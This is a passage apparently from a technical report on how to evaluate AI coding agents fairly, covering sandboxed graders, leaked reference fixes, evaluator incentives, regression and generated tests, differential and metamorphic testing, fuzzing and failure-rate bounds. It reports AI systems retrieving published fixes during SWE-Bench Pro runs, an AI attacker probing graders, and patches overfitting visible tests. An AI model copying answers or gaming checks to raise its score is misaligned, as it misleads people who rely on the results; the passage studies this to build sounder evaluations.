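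Programming contests faced this problem long before AI systems did, because they also run code written to earn a high score. At the earliest International Olympiads in Informatics, team leaders compiled, ran and scored programs by hand from contestants' diskettes. The olympiad first used fully automatic grading in 1999. Maggiolo and Mascellani (2012), in *Introducing CMS*, trace this change and describe the system they built for the 2012 contest. Its worker programs compile and run each submission inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and a separate service turns the results into scores. The grading system has its own network, which contestants can reach only through the web server that receives their submissions.

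AI evaluations can borrow most of this, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that an AI system hands the grader an environment it has been free to modify, whereas a contestant submits one program. The evaluator first has to reduce that environment to a limited set of files, which is why so much of the work in SplitBench goes into freezing the candidate.

### Closing access to published solutions

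A secure grader will still pass a correct patch that the AI system copied. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed, so the reference patch is often on the public web, and sometimes in the project history supplied with the task. The copied patch fixes the bug, and no test of its behaviour can reveal where it came from. Copying may not matter to someone deciding whether to merge the patch, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how well the system would repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

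In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own AI models, measured how restricting a model's access to information changes its score on SWE-Bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, scored 87.1% with the usual access and 73.0% when Cursor hid the project's history and allowed network access only to registries of software packages. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

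An AI auditor also read the logs of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the system had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Those attempts account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, yet the score fell by only 14 points with the restrictions in place. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of these tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. The restrictions also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so the 14-point drop doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

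The effect varies enough between systems to change their ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages, Jain reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.15% with the usual access, ahead of Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, which scored 76.33%. Under the restrictions, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.60%, behind Opus 4.6 at 76.06%. When the software vendor Superconductor closed access to the solutions in the project history in its own tests, the agent that had ranked first fell to eighth.

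An evaluator using old public bugs should therefore remove the later history before the AI system starts work and block any network access the task doesn't need. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later history from the environments they distribute, but Cursor had been using older copies. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions, but warns that they may be incomplete and may be missing from the versions other people download. Two evaluators' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable unless both also report what the AI system could access.

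Allowing or blocking whole sites doesn't control what an AI system does on the sites it can use. A sealed environment also can't remove a solution that the model saw in training, and OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" when it stopped using the benchmark. Tasks from private projects avoid much of this problem and let the AI system use the web as it would in ordinary work. Cursor prefers them for this reason, but outsiders can't inspect them.

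### Who operates the evaluator

Technical separation protects the verdict from the code being judged, but the people who run the evaluation can still influence the outcome. They choose the settings, decide which attempts count and select which results to publish. They may be the AI system's developers, the benchmark's maintainers or a third party.

A developer has the easiest access to its own system and can test it before release, but it also has the most to gain from a high score. Not every developer's result is suspect. Cursor, for example, published an unfavorable result, reporting that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. But Cursor also argues in its report for private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench, and readers have to trust a developer's results on tests they can't see. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's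 announcement of GPT-5.5, which included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but no information about the benchmark's contents or vetting.

When a benchmark's maintainers run the evaluation, they can test every AI system the same way. In February 2026, the maintainers of SWE-bench ran a full set of current models with their own simple agent program. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the AI companies. He also noted that the maintainers seldom update the official leaderboard, so a buyer who wants a result for a new model may have to wait or rely on the developer's own result.

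A third party, such as the Center for AI Safety, has less of a stake in the reputation of either the model or the benchmark. It can still produce misleading results if the companies it tests control which scores appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined Chatbot Arena, a third-party leaderboard for general chat models, and found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like, and that one company had tested 27 versions privately.

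As with self-assigned scores, picking the highest of many results tends to select an overstated one. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score will on average be about four points above the true value. An outside operator can prevent this by requiring companies to name the version in advance, or by publishing every attempt.

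Ganhotra proposes a rule for all operators: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of

- how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks and which ones they removed;
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the request does not state;
- what the operator did to limit leaks of the solutions;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

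He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. He thinks OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro did not meet it because OpenAI published its conclusions without the labels for individual tasks. Other evaluators therefore could not drop the faulty tasks and recompute their scores.

The proposal mainly covers the quality of the benchmark. To let outsiders check individual verdicts, the operator would also have to keep the frozen candidate and the values it returned, as SplitBench does. Publishing everything at once would expose the expected answers and spoil the tests for later use. An operator could give the full record to an auditor and publish only the parts that don't reveal the answers, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

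Running an evaluator externally costs money, takes time and depends on the developers' cooperation. When Houlamy and colleagues ran their AI attacker against the original graders, the model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. The study accessed the model through a special programme for defensive security work, and an evaluator without such access might have completed even fewer attempts. If the model runs on the developer's servers, those servers also receive whatever the AI system reads during the test, so an outside evaluator can withhold the expected answers from the developer but not the request itself.

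Having an outside operator run the tests doesn't fix faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and a broken task produces the same wrong verdict whoever runs it. An outside operator also doesn't make small score differences meaningful. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that the results could not establish which entry was better in any pair.

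## Measuring whether the change works and what it breaks

After freezing a candidate and preparing a clean environment for it, the evaluator runs tests to make the first two measurements. SWE-bench's rule reduces those runs to a single verdict, but they can also show which old behaviour has stopped working and how many tests gave no usable result.

### Running every test on three versions

The evaluator runs the tests that existed before the change, and those the developers wrote for their fix, on three versions of the program: the original, the original with the reference patch, and the original with the candidate patch. Each run starts from a clean copy. A test's results on the original and reference versions determine how to interpret its result on the candidate version.

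*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows exec(s, R) to be unresolved, as well as pass or fail, when a run gives no usable verdict, for example because the test machine broke down. The table below applies this to the extra-cent patch, which adds a cent to the first diner's share even when the bill divides evenly. The payment app now has a few more invented tests.

| Test | Original | Reference patch | Extra-cent patch | Entry in the result profile |
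|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cents among 3 | fail | pass | pass | new behaviour works |
| 900 cents among 3 | pass | pass | fail | regression |
| Log in with a password | pass | pass | pass | old behaviour kept |
| Refund a 900-cent bill | pass | pass | timeout | unresolved, run again |
| 1,000 cents among 3, all shares equal | pass | fail | fail | obsolete, not counted |
| Look up an exchange rate | fail | fail | fail | already failed, no information |
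| Print on a Windows printer | skipped | skipped | skipped | no information |

The profile would show that the only fail-to-pass test passes and that, of three pass-to-pass tests, one passes, one shows a regression and one is unresolved.

The timeout could be a second regression. Suppose the refund routine subtracts payments from the bill until the balance is exactly zero. With an extra cent in the first payment, the balance skips from 299 to −1 and the routine never stops. A busy machine could also have caused the timeout, so the evaluator should run the test again with a longer limit and check where the program was when time ran out. If the result is still unclear, the test has not passed, but the profile should list it separately from the wrong answers. Lu and colleagues keep unresolved runs in the total and give them no credit, since otherwise a score could rise just because some runs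 produced no result.

The equal-shares test shows why the reference patch needs its own run. The test passed before the change and fails after both the candidate and the developers' own fix, because the request makes equal shares impossible for a 1,000-cent bill. Without the reference run, the candidate's failure would look like a regression.

The last two tests leave gaps in the evaluation. The exchange-rate test needs the network, which the evaluator has blocked, so it would fail whether or not the candidate had damaged that part of the app. The printer test never ran. But if a test runs on the reference patch and is skipped only on the candidate, the evaluator should treat it like a missing test, because the candidate may have caused the skip.

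A bug that nobody has fixed yet has no reference patch, so the middle column is empty. Wu and colleagues recommend stating what replaces it, such as tests written from the request or a maintainer's review. For each test that passed before and fails now, somebody then has to decide whether the request was meant to change the behaviour it checks.

### Two results instead of one

Under SWE-bench's rule, the extra-cent patch fails, just as an empty patch does. The empty patch leaves the bug in place and breaks nothing, while the extra-cent patch fixes the reported bill but causes a regression. Someone choosing which of the two to repair or ship needs to know both whether each patch fixes the bug and whether it breaks anything else.

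A patch can add the new behaviour correctly and still break existing behaviour. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tested for this while giving two AI models access to the benchmark's acceptance tests, which evaluations normally withhold. Of the 223 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed those tests, 13 failed regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o.

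A newer model can also solve more tasks than its predecessor while breaking existing tests more often, which solve rates alone would not show. *TensorBench* (2026), which has coding agents extend a framework for numerical computing, reports that 36.7% of Codex 5.4's patches broke at least one existing test. That share was higher than for the version before it and the version after it, although the share of tasks solved rose with each version.

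Regression tests alone are just as incomplete. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined methods for trimming unneeded edits from 6,724 patches. When pass-to-pass tests were the only check, trimming removed 2,540 pieces that were needed by the study's fuller standard. This is expected, because the unpatched program already passes every pass-to-pass test.

### Choosing the regression tests

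A large project may have tens of thousands of tests, and running them all on several hundred candidates can take longer than the time available to choose one. Evaluators usually run only the tests near the edit, such as those for the changed file or for functions that call it. These tests finish quickly and catch the most direct damage, but they miss effects on distant parts of the program. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, *PatchDiff*, which ran all available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed the tests selected by SWE-bench Verified, and 68 of the patches failed.

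Better selection methods reduce this loss without removing it. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) presents TestPrune, which uses the bug report to pick relevant tests. Its selections were on average over a thousand times smaller than the full suite and ran 71% of the faulty lines that the full suite ran. A test must run a faulty line to reveal the fault, but it can still miss the fault after running the line.

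The evaluator should select the regression tests itself. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that older repair agents often ran regression tests but differed widely in whether they picked relevant ones. One agent ran tests from SWE-bench's pass-to-pass list in 4% of cases, and another did so in every case. When several candidates compete, selecting tests by edit location would also give different tests to candidates that edit different files. Running all the selected tests on every candidate keeps the comparison fair.

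Running the project's whole test suite catches damage far from the change, but it takes more machine time and flaky tests raise false alarms. It still can't detect the loss of behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that this gap grows when an AI system handles one request after another. Ten models worked through chains of up to 20 requests on the same program, and the evaluator kept the hidden tests of each completed request as regression tests for the later ones. Previously passing tests broke at 1,251 of the points that the study classed as regressions. The broken tests included hidden tests of an earlier request at 1,111 of these points, and were all from the project's original suite at only 126. An evaluator that ran only the original suite could therefore have missed up to 89% of these cases. The classification is approximate because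 AI judges assigned the causes, but the results support adding each completed request's tests to the regression suite of a long-running project.

Programs that depend on the changed one are the third source of tests. Suppose a restaurant's accounting program calls `split_bill(total=1000, people=3)`, and a candidate renames the second argument to `diners`. The payment app's own tests supply the two numbers without naming them, so they still pass, but the accounting program crashes. Only the accounting program's tests would reveal the problem. Such tests matter most for libraries, whose main users are other programs. But an evaluator can run only the dependent programs it can obtain, which excludes most companies' internal software, and each program covers only the functions it uses. A dependent program may also rely on accidental behavior that the library never promised to preserve, so when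 its tests fail, a person has to judge whether the change or the dependent program is at fault.

A sensible compromise is to screen a large pool of candidates with the tests near the edits, then run the whole suite on those that might be accepted. If the project is a library, the second step would also include the tests of a few important programs that depend on it.

### Counting what broke

Regression results often appear as a percentage of tests passed, which is not very informative for a large suite. If the payment app had 20,000 tests and the extra-cent patch failed one, the result would be 99.995%. With 50 tests it would be 98%. The same customers are overcharged in both cases, and the percentages differ only because the larger suite has more tests of things the patch never touched. It is more useful to report that the patch broke one behaviour, making bills that divide evenly a cent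 too high.

Percentages also shift when the set of patches changes. *TDAD* (2026) evaluated a method that tells a coding agent which existing tests its edits might affect. With the method, the number of failed pass-to-pass tests fell from 562 to 155, and the failure rate over all pass-to-pass tests fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. These figures imply that the total number of tests fell from roughly 9,200 to 8,500, because the agent submitted fewer patches when it used the method. The smaller total makes little difference here, since both measures fell by about 70%, but *TDAD* warns that a rate can rise just because a system submits fewer patches.

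A count of failed tests is better than a percentage, but it doesn't show how many behaviours broke. One patch in the same study broke 322 tests, which could mean extensive damage or a single mistake that stops a shared file from loading. *TDAD* reports both the share of patches with any regression and the share of tests broken. It prefers the second because it distinguishes a patch that breaks one test from one that breaks a hundred. An evaluator can also group the failures by cause and name the behaviour lost in each group. This takes some reading, but it is usually needed only for the few candidates close to acceptance.

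A project with few tests will show few regressions, so the profile should also give the number of pass-to-pass tests that ran. Regression counts are a fair way to compare candidates on one task, because all of them are run against the same tests. Across projects, the counts mostly reflect how much testing each project does.

### Keeping a result for every test

None of this is possible if the evaluator stores only a total, because a candidate that fixes one failing test and breaks another leaves the total unchanged. Some test programs also report success when every test was skipped. The evaluator should store each test's name and its outcome on all three versions, along with the raw log, so that others can check how it determined the outcomes.

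*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes errors in that step in SWE-bench. The benchmark's evaluator identified passing tests by searching the test program's printed output, using a separate log reader for each project. These readers averaged 23 lines of code. In one Django task, the log gave a test's name on one line, and the test's description followed by "ok" on the next. The log reader read only the second line, so it stored the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a pass-to-pass test and left the real name off the list. In another task, 55 pass-to-pass entries came from misread log lines.

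Yu and colleagues corrected the log reader and rebuilt the lists of required tests, which changed 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the benchmark, and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. They then rechecked patches that AI systems had submitted to the public leaderboards by December 2024. On Lite, 64 patches that had counted as passing now failed, as did 79 on Verified. The two task sets overlap, so these figures should not be added. The patches and the developers' tests were the same as before, so the outcomes changed only because the results were read differently.

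They also looked for behaviour that the developers' tests had missed. In one task, the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, x and y, when fitting a curve. The original test used data with gaps in both. An AI system's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately, so when only x had gaps, the two lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error. A new test with gaps only in x exposed this. Together, the new tests and the corrected log reader revealed 176 wrongly accepted patches on Lite and 169 on Verified, and changed 18 of 44 leaderboard positions on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two systems on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, both scored 53.6% after the corrections.

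An evaluator can avoid the log-reading errors by having the test program write its results to a structured file, which most test programs can do. It should also compare the test names in each run with the expected list. If the reference run is missing a listed name or includes an unlisted one, that points to a fault in the evaluator.

### Visible and withheld tests

The profile should also state, for each test, whether the AI system could see its content or result while working, because passing a visible test is weaker evidence that the change works. Smith, Barr and colleagues raised this concern before today's AI systems existed. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, they criticised evaluations of automatic program repair that judged a patch with the same tests used to construct it. A patch that passes those tests but fails others is said to overfit, like a statistical model that fits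 its training data and little else.

An AI system that fixes a newly reported bug usually has no test for it, so many systems write their own. Ahmed and colleagues measured how far passing such tests can be trusted, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one program used one of the models to write a patch, and another program used the same model to write tests from the bug report and the original code. The researchers then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on every patch that passed the generated tests.

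When a patch failed the generated tests, a refinement loop showed the model the tests and the error logs and let it revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The next table gives the share of patches that passed the generated tests but failed the withheld evaluation.

| Patches that passed the generated tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 58 of 176 (33.0%) |
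| Only after refinement | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Both groups together | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Both numbers in each fraction grew because refinement added patches to the group. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 229 patches that had already passed did not enter the loop, so none of them got worse. Refinement added 22 patches, 14 of them wrong, which raised the denominator to 251 and the numerator to 64. The overall rate rose because the added patches were wrong far more often than the original 229, perhaps partly because they came from harder tasks, where the first attempt had already failed.

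Refinement produced some correct patches, eight with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But one of those eight had been correct before the loop started, and on two other tasks the loop turned a correct patch into a wrong one, so the net gain was five. Hiding the text of the tests did not help much either. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned only whether its patch had passed, 18 patches got through the loop and 13 of them failed the withheld tests.

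Both models are now old, and newer ones may write better patches and better tests, so we shouldn't assume these percentages apply to current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. Each round of revision against a visible test favours patches that pass that test, whether or not they do what the user asked.

### How well current systems' tests sort patches

Lu and colleagues studied newer models on a more demanding task, writing tests that tell correct patches from incorrect ones. They chose 619 tasks in ten programming languages and collected 82,579 candidate patches from coding agents' earlier attempts, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect per task. Twelve coding-agent configurations, each a model combined with an agent program, wrote tests for the tasks, and the researchers ran those tests on every patch.

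The usual standard for a generated test is the reference transition: it must fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterward. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, met this standard on 59.29% of the tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21%. The 9.21% was the best result of the twelve configurations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 11.5%, though the lead over the next two was too small to be reliable. Claude Opus 5 reproduced the reference transition more often, on 68.17% of tasks, but sorted all the patches correctly on only 7.11%.

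The second requirement is harder partly because it needs many more correct verdicts. The reference transition needs two, while complete sorting needs about 133 more. If each of those were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 133 would be right on about 7% of tasks. Real errors are correlated, because many wrong patches contain the same mistake and one missing assertion lets them all through. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches on average, but they rejected all 89 on 47.66% of tasks. That would almost never happen on a task if errors were independent, so the errors must have been concentrated in the remaining tasks.

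The other difficulty is that stricter assertions catch more wrong patches but also reject more correct patches that solve the problem in another way. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were strict and accepted only 50.20% of correct patches on average. Checking the reference transition doesn't detect this because it involves a single correct implementation.

A task from the web server Caddy shows both errors in one set of tests. The request was to let a setting called `default_bind` accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test met the reference transition. However, it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require, so it rejected a patch they accept. The request mentions neither the order nor the empty setting.

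In this study, therefore, a patch is "correct" if it passed the benchmarks' official tests and "incorrect" if it failed them. If those tests miss a wrong patch, it counts as correct, and a generated test that catches it loses credit. Lu and colleagues used an AI judge followed by human review to remove tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but the Caddy task remained in the final set. They also removed tasks whose reference transition was easy to reproduce, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary bugs. A larger or more varied pool of patches gives a test more chances to make a mistake, so the 9.21% figure applies only to this pool.

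These results are a reason not to let generated tests alone decide the verdict when an evaluator has no developer-written tests. If a patch fails a generated test, the evaluator should compare the test's assertion with the request before rejecting the patch. If the patch passes, the evaluator should record the pass under its own heading in the profile and note which model wrote the test and whether the same model wrote the patch.

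## Testing candidates on changed inputs

Developers write tests for the inputs they think of, and an AI system may write its code with the same inputs in mind. The lump-sum patch, for example, passes because neither test bill has more than one cent left over. The third measurement in the result profile is whether the finished program still behaves correctly on inputs its author did not see. The evaluator measures this by running the frozen candidate on changed inputs.

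Rewording the request tests the AI system rather than any one program, because each rewording produces a new program. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) altered the descriptions of coding tasks, starting with the smallest changes. Each of the four older models they tested wrote a new program for each version until a program behaved differently from the one written for the original wording. This measures how much the wording can change before the code goes wrong. Someone deciding whether to merge a particular patch needs the tests on the finished program.

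### Four methods on one small function

The simplest method is to alter inputs that already appear in the tests, such as by raising or lowering a number by one, removing or repeating an item in a list, or deleting a few characters from a piece of text. The test bill splits 1,000 cents among three people, so changing either number by one gives bills of 999 and 1,001 cents and parties of two and four. The lump-sum patch fails on 1,001 cents because it charges both leftover cents to the first diner, who pays 335 cents while the others pay 333.

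An altered input has no expected result, since the old answer no longer applies. For `split_bill`, the evaluator can check the shares against the request, but few requests are precise enough for that, so a person or a reference program usually has to supply the answers. Small alterations also stay close to the original inputs, so they can miss a fault that appears only with, say, parties of ten.

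Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this method to enlarge HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Their tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, altered them automatically, and used the outputs of the benchmark's reference solutions as the expected answers. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. One problem was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. With the larger test set, the measured success rates of 26 models fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts, and two openly available models overtook ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in some of the reference solutions, which can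 produce wrong expected answers.

EvalPlus used differential testing, which runs the candidate and a reference program on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand. For `split_bill`, the reference program is the developers' fixed version. The comparison exposes the fault in the lump-sum patch on a bill of 1,100 cents, but it also flags the last-diners patch, which is correct. It can't detect a fault that the candidate shares with the reference program.

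Metamorphic testing can work without a reference program or known answers because it checks a relation that must hold between two runs. For example, if a bill for three people goes up by three cents, each share should go up by one cent. However, the lump-sum patch, the extra-cent patch and the original program all satisfy this relation. Adding one cent to the bill gives a better relation. With the shares listed from smallest to largest, exactly one should rise, and by one cent. When the bill goes from 1,001 to 1,002 cents, the lump-sum patch's shares change from 333, 333 and 335 to 334, 334 and 334, which breaks the relation. But this relation still misses errors that affect both runs equally. A candidate that began by adding a cent to every bill would satisfy it and overcharge every party.

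Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and, in its simplest form, checks only for crashes and hangs. This check doesn't require knowing the correct output, so it is easy to apply to almost any program, but it can't detect a wrong answer.

The table shows what the evaluator would find by applying each method to enough bills for three people. The three wrong versions are the original program, the lump-sum patch and the extra-cent patch.

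| Method | Source of the expected result | Wrong versions detected | Last-diners patch (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | The request | 3 of 3 | accepted |
| Differential testing | The developers' fixed version | 3 of 3 | flagged |
| Metamorphic testing, three cents more | A relation between two runs | 0 of 3 | accepted |
| Metamorphic testing, one cent more | A relation between two runs | 3 of 3 | accepted |
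| Fuzzing | The program must not crash or hang | 0 of 3 | accepted |

In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) tested AI translations of scientific programs from CUDA to OpenMP, two ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. They generated inputs automatically and compared each translation's output with the original program's. In a simulation of neurons, the AI model had left out the line that counts down the time before a neuron can fire again. The translation passed the tests on all three inputs the developers had supplied but failed on two generated inputs, one with 1,280 neurons and a single time step, the other with 409,600 neurons and 200 steps.

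Calculations on different hardware can round differently, so the check for this program allowed a difference of 0.001. Loosening such a tolerance avoids flagging harmless rounding but can hide small faults. The reference program can also be wrong. In three of the 16 applications, Ludwig and colleagues found inputs on which the developers' own program failed and the translation passed.

### When a patch and the reference disagree

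*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports the PatchDiff audit mentioned earlier, in which 68 of 877 passing patches from three AI systems failed the wider developer tests. The 68 exclude patches that failed only flaky tests or tests of coding style. PatchDiff is a differential-testing tool that the researchers built to search for differences in behaviour between each patch and the reference patch.

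PatchDiff records which functions run when the developers' tests reach the edited code. It selects up to ten of the functions that those tests call directly, prioritizing the ones closest to the edit. It gives an AI model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how the tests reach the edit, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To exclude flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps only those that pass every time on one version and fail at least once on the other.

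PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed the wider developer tests. The developer tests caught 23 patches that PatchDiff missed, so an evaluator should run both.

Rejecting all 260 patches would have lowered the three systems' solve rates by 14 to 19 percentage points. But a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand, comparing each with the issue, the test results and the reference patch. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

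One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates produced an error about imaginary numbers. The AI system's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, but this meant SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tried to create such a point, and only the reference patch rejected it. Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like this one, and another six fixed only part of the problem.

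For two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a change in the reference patch that was unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input for which the program's behaviour was undefined.

Most of the 51 undecided cases involved details the issue did not specify. In one, from the plotting library Matplotlib, a user could not save a figure because one part of it, the canvas, could not be stored. The AI system's patch left the canvas empty when the program reloaded the figure, while the developers' fix kept it available. The issue did not specify what should happen to the canvas after loading. The last-diners patch differs from its reference in a similar way, but the `split_bill` request is precise enough to show that both are acceptable.

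Wu and colleagues consider a difference strong evidence of an error when the input is valid for the task and the request determines the correct behaviour. Otherwise, it gives a reviewer something specific to examine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a human patch may be only one of several acceptable designs. An evaluator that turned every difference into a required test would therefore reject correct patches, as the generated tests that Lu and colleagues studied often did.

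If the 77 inspected patches are representative, about 11% of the 877 passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' solve rates by about six percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. Some patches may also have had faults that neither method found. The three systems and GPT-4o mini, which wrote PatchDiff's tests, are now old, so these percentages do not describe current systems. A stronger model would probably find more differences, but it could not determine the intended behavior when an issue is unclear.

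Finding no difference doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) shows how this limits the use of further testing in comparisons. Suppose two AI systems tie on every bug except one, for which they submit different patches that nobody has reviewed. More tests might show that one or both patches are wrong, but they can't prove either correct, so they can't produce a winner. In one such case, Nafis ran three test campaigns that took 34.7 hours of computing without a result, then settled the comparison in 0.8 hours by rerunning the developers' fix.

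### Fuzzing AI-written utilities

Fuzzing avoids most of these disputes about the expected result, since a crash is almost always a fault. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used fuzzing to compare ten standard Linux programs with new versions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from their documentation, under human supervision. The programs included `grep`, which searches text, and `make`, which builds software. The model could not read or run the existing programs during the work, though it may have seen their code in training. The researchers also barred it from fuzzing its own programs, to keep that test for the final comparison.

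The researchers fuzzed both versions in two ways. The older technique used 4,280 random test cases, some as large as 100 MB, with randomly chosen command-line options. The newer technique used AFL++, a tool that starts from a few sample inputs and alters them. When an altered input reaches new parts of the code, AFL++ alters it further. They traced each crash or hang to its cause and counted each cause only once per version of a program.

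| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing programs | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| AI-written programs | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Four of the five failures in the AI-written programs also occurred in the existing versions, for the same reasons. Three of those four came from libraries that both versions used. The fifth was a hang in `ptx`, which makes indexes. The AI system had chosen such a slow method that a 2.6 MB file without line breaks took over ten minutes. Seven of the 19 failures in the existing programs were in one file-transfer program, `tnftp`. Without `tnftp`, the AI-written programs would still have fewer failures than the existing ones, 4 compared with 12.

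These results are weak evidence that the AI-written programs do their jobs, because a program can avoid crashing by doing less. An empty program would have had no failures. The existing `tnftp` crashed while handling certain characters outside the basic English set. The AI-written version avoided the crash but silently discarded such characters when a user typed them at its prompt. This counts as an improvement in the fuzzing results.

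Fuzzing that only watches for crashes would not have revealed the features missing from the AI-written `make`. The program passed all its own tests and went through more than 20 rounds of AI review, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and then needed about another week to add and repair features.

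The comparison also covers only ten programs, one AI model and a workflow with a lot of checking. AFL++ could not test one of the programs, `less`, because that program needs an interactive terminal. The totals count faults but don't measure how often a user would encounter them, so the evaluator needs a failure rate for that.

### From failures to a failure rate

Before calculating a failure rate, the evaluator must decide which inputs are valid. Splitting a bill among zero people crashes the original `split_bill`, but the request didn't cover a bill with no diners. Liu and colleagues attached conditions to the tasks, such as requiring a number to be greater than zero, and discarded generated inputs that broke them. The evaluator should set these conditions before seeing any results, because it is tempting to call an input invalid after a favoured candidate fails on it. If the program is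 supposed to reject bad input with a clear message, that behaviour needs its own test.

The failure rate also depends on how often each kind of input appears. Suppose the evaluator draws bills of up to 100,000 cents and parties of one to ten, with every combination equally likely. The lump-sum patch would fail on about 51% of these inputs. If instead 90% of bills are for two people and the rest are for three, it would fail on only about 3%, because a bill for two never leaves more than one cent over. The result profile should therefore state which distribution the evaluator used. To keep the test fair, the evaluator should draw the inputs using a secret random seed after freezing the candidates, and run every candidate on the same inputs.

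The evaluator should group these failures by cause, as with failed regression tests. In a sample of 300 bills from the first distribution, the lump-sum patch would fail about 150 times because of one mistake, while another candidate might fail only three times but for three unrelated reasons. The profile should give the number of causes and the share of inputs that failed.

A candidate that passes every input may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a share r of the inputs in the distribution, the chance that n independently drawn inputs all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% with n = 300 gives

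r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a candidate passes all 300 inputs, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%, because a candidate with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty. For n inputs with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. A 1% failure rate may be too high for a payment app, since it would allow 100 wrong splits in every 10,000 bills.

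This limit applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. The lump-sum patch would pass 300 bills for two people without a failure, yet it fails on eight in ten bills for ten people. The limit also requires independent inputs, so it can't be drawn from a clean result on altered copies of one starting bill, or from a clean result with AFL++, which chooses its inputs partly based on earlier runs. Finally, the limit covers only faults that the check can detect. If the evaluator checked only for crashes, the limit applies to the crash rate, not to the rate of wrong answers.

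Screening many candidates weakens the result further. Of 100 wrong candidates that each fail on 1% of inputs, about five would pass all 300. An evaluator that chooses from a large pool should test its choice again on fresh inputs. It should also use fresh inputs to test a patch that an AI system has revised after seeing the failing inputs.
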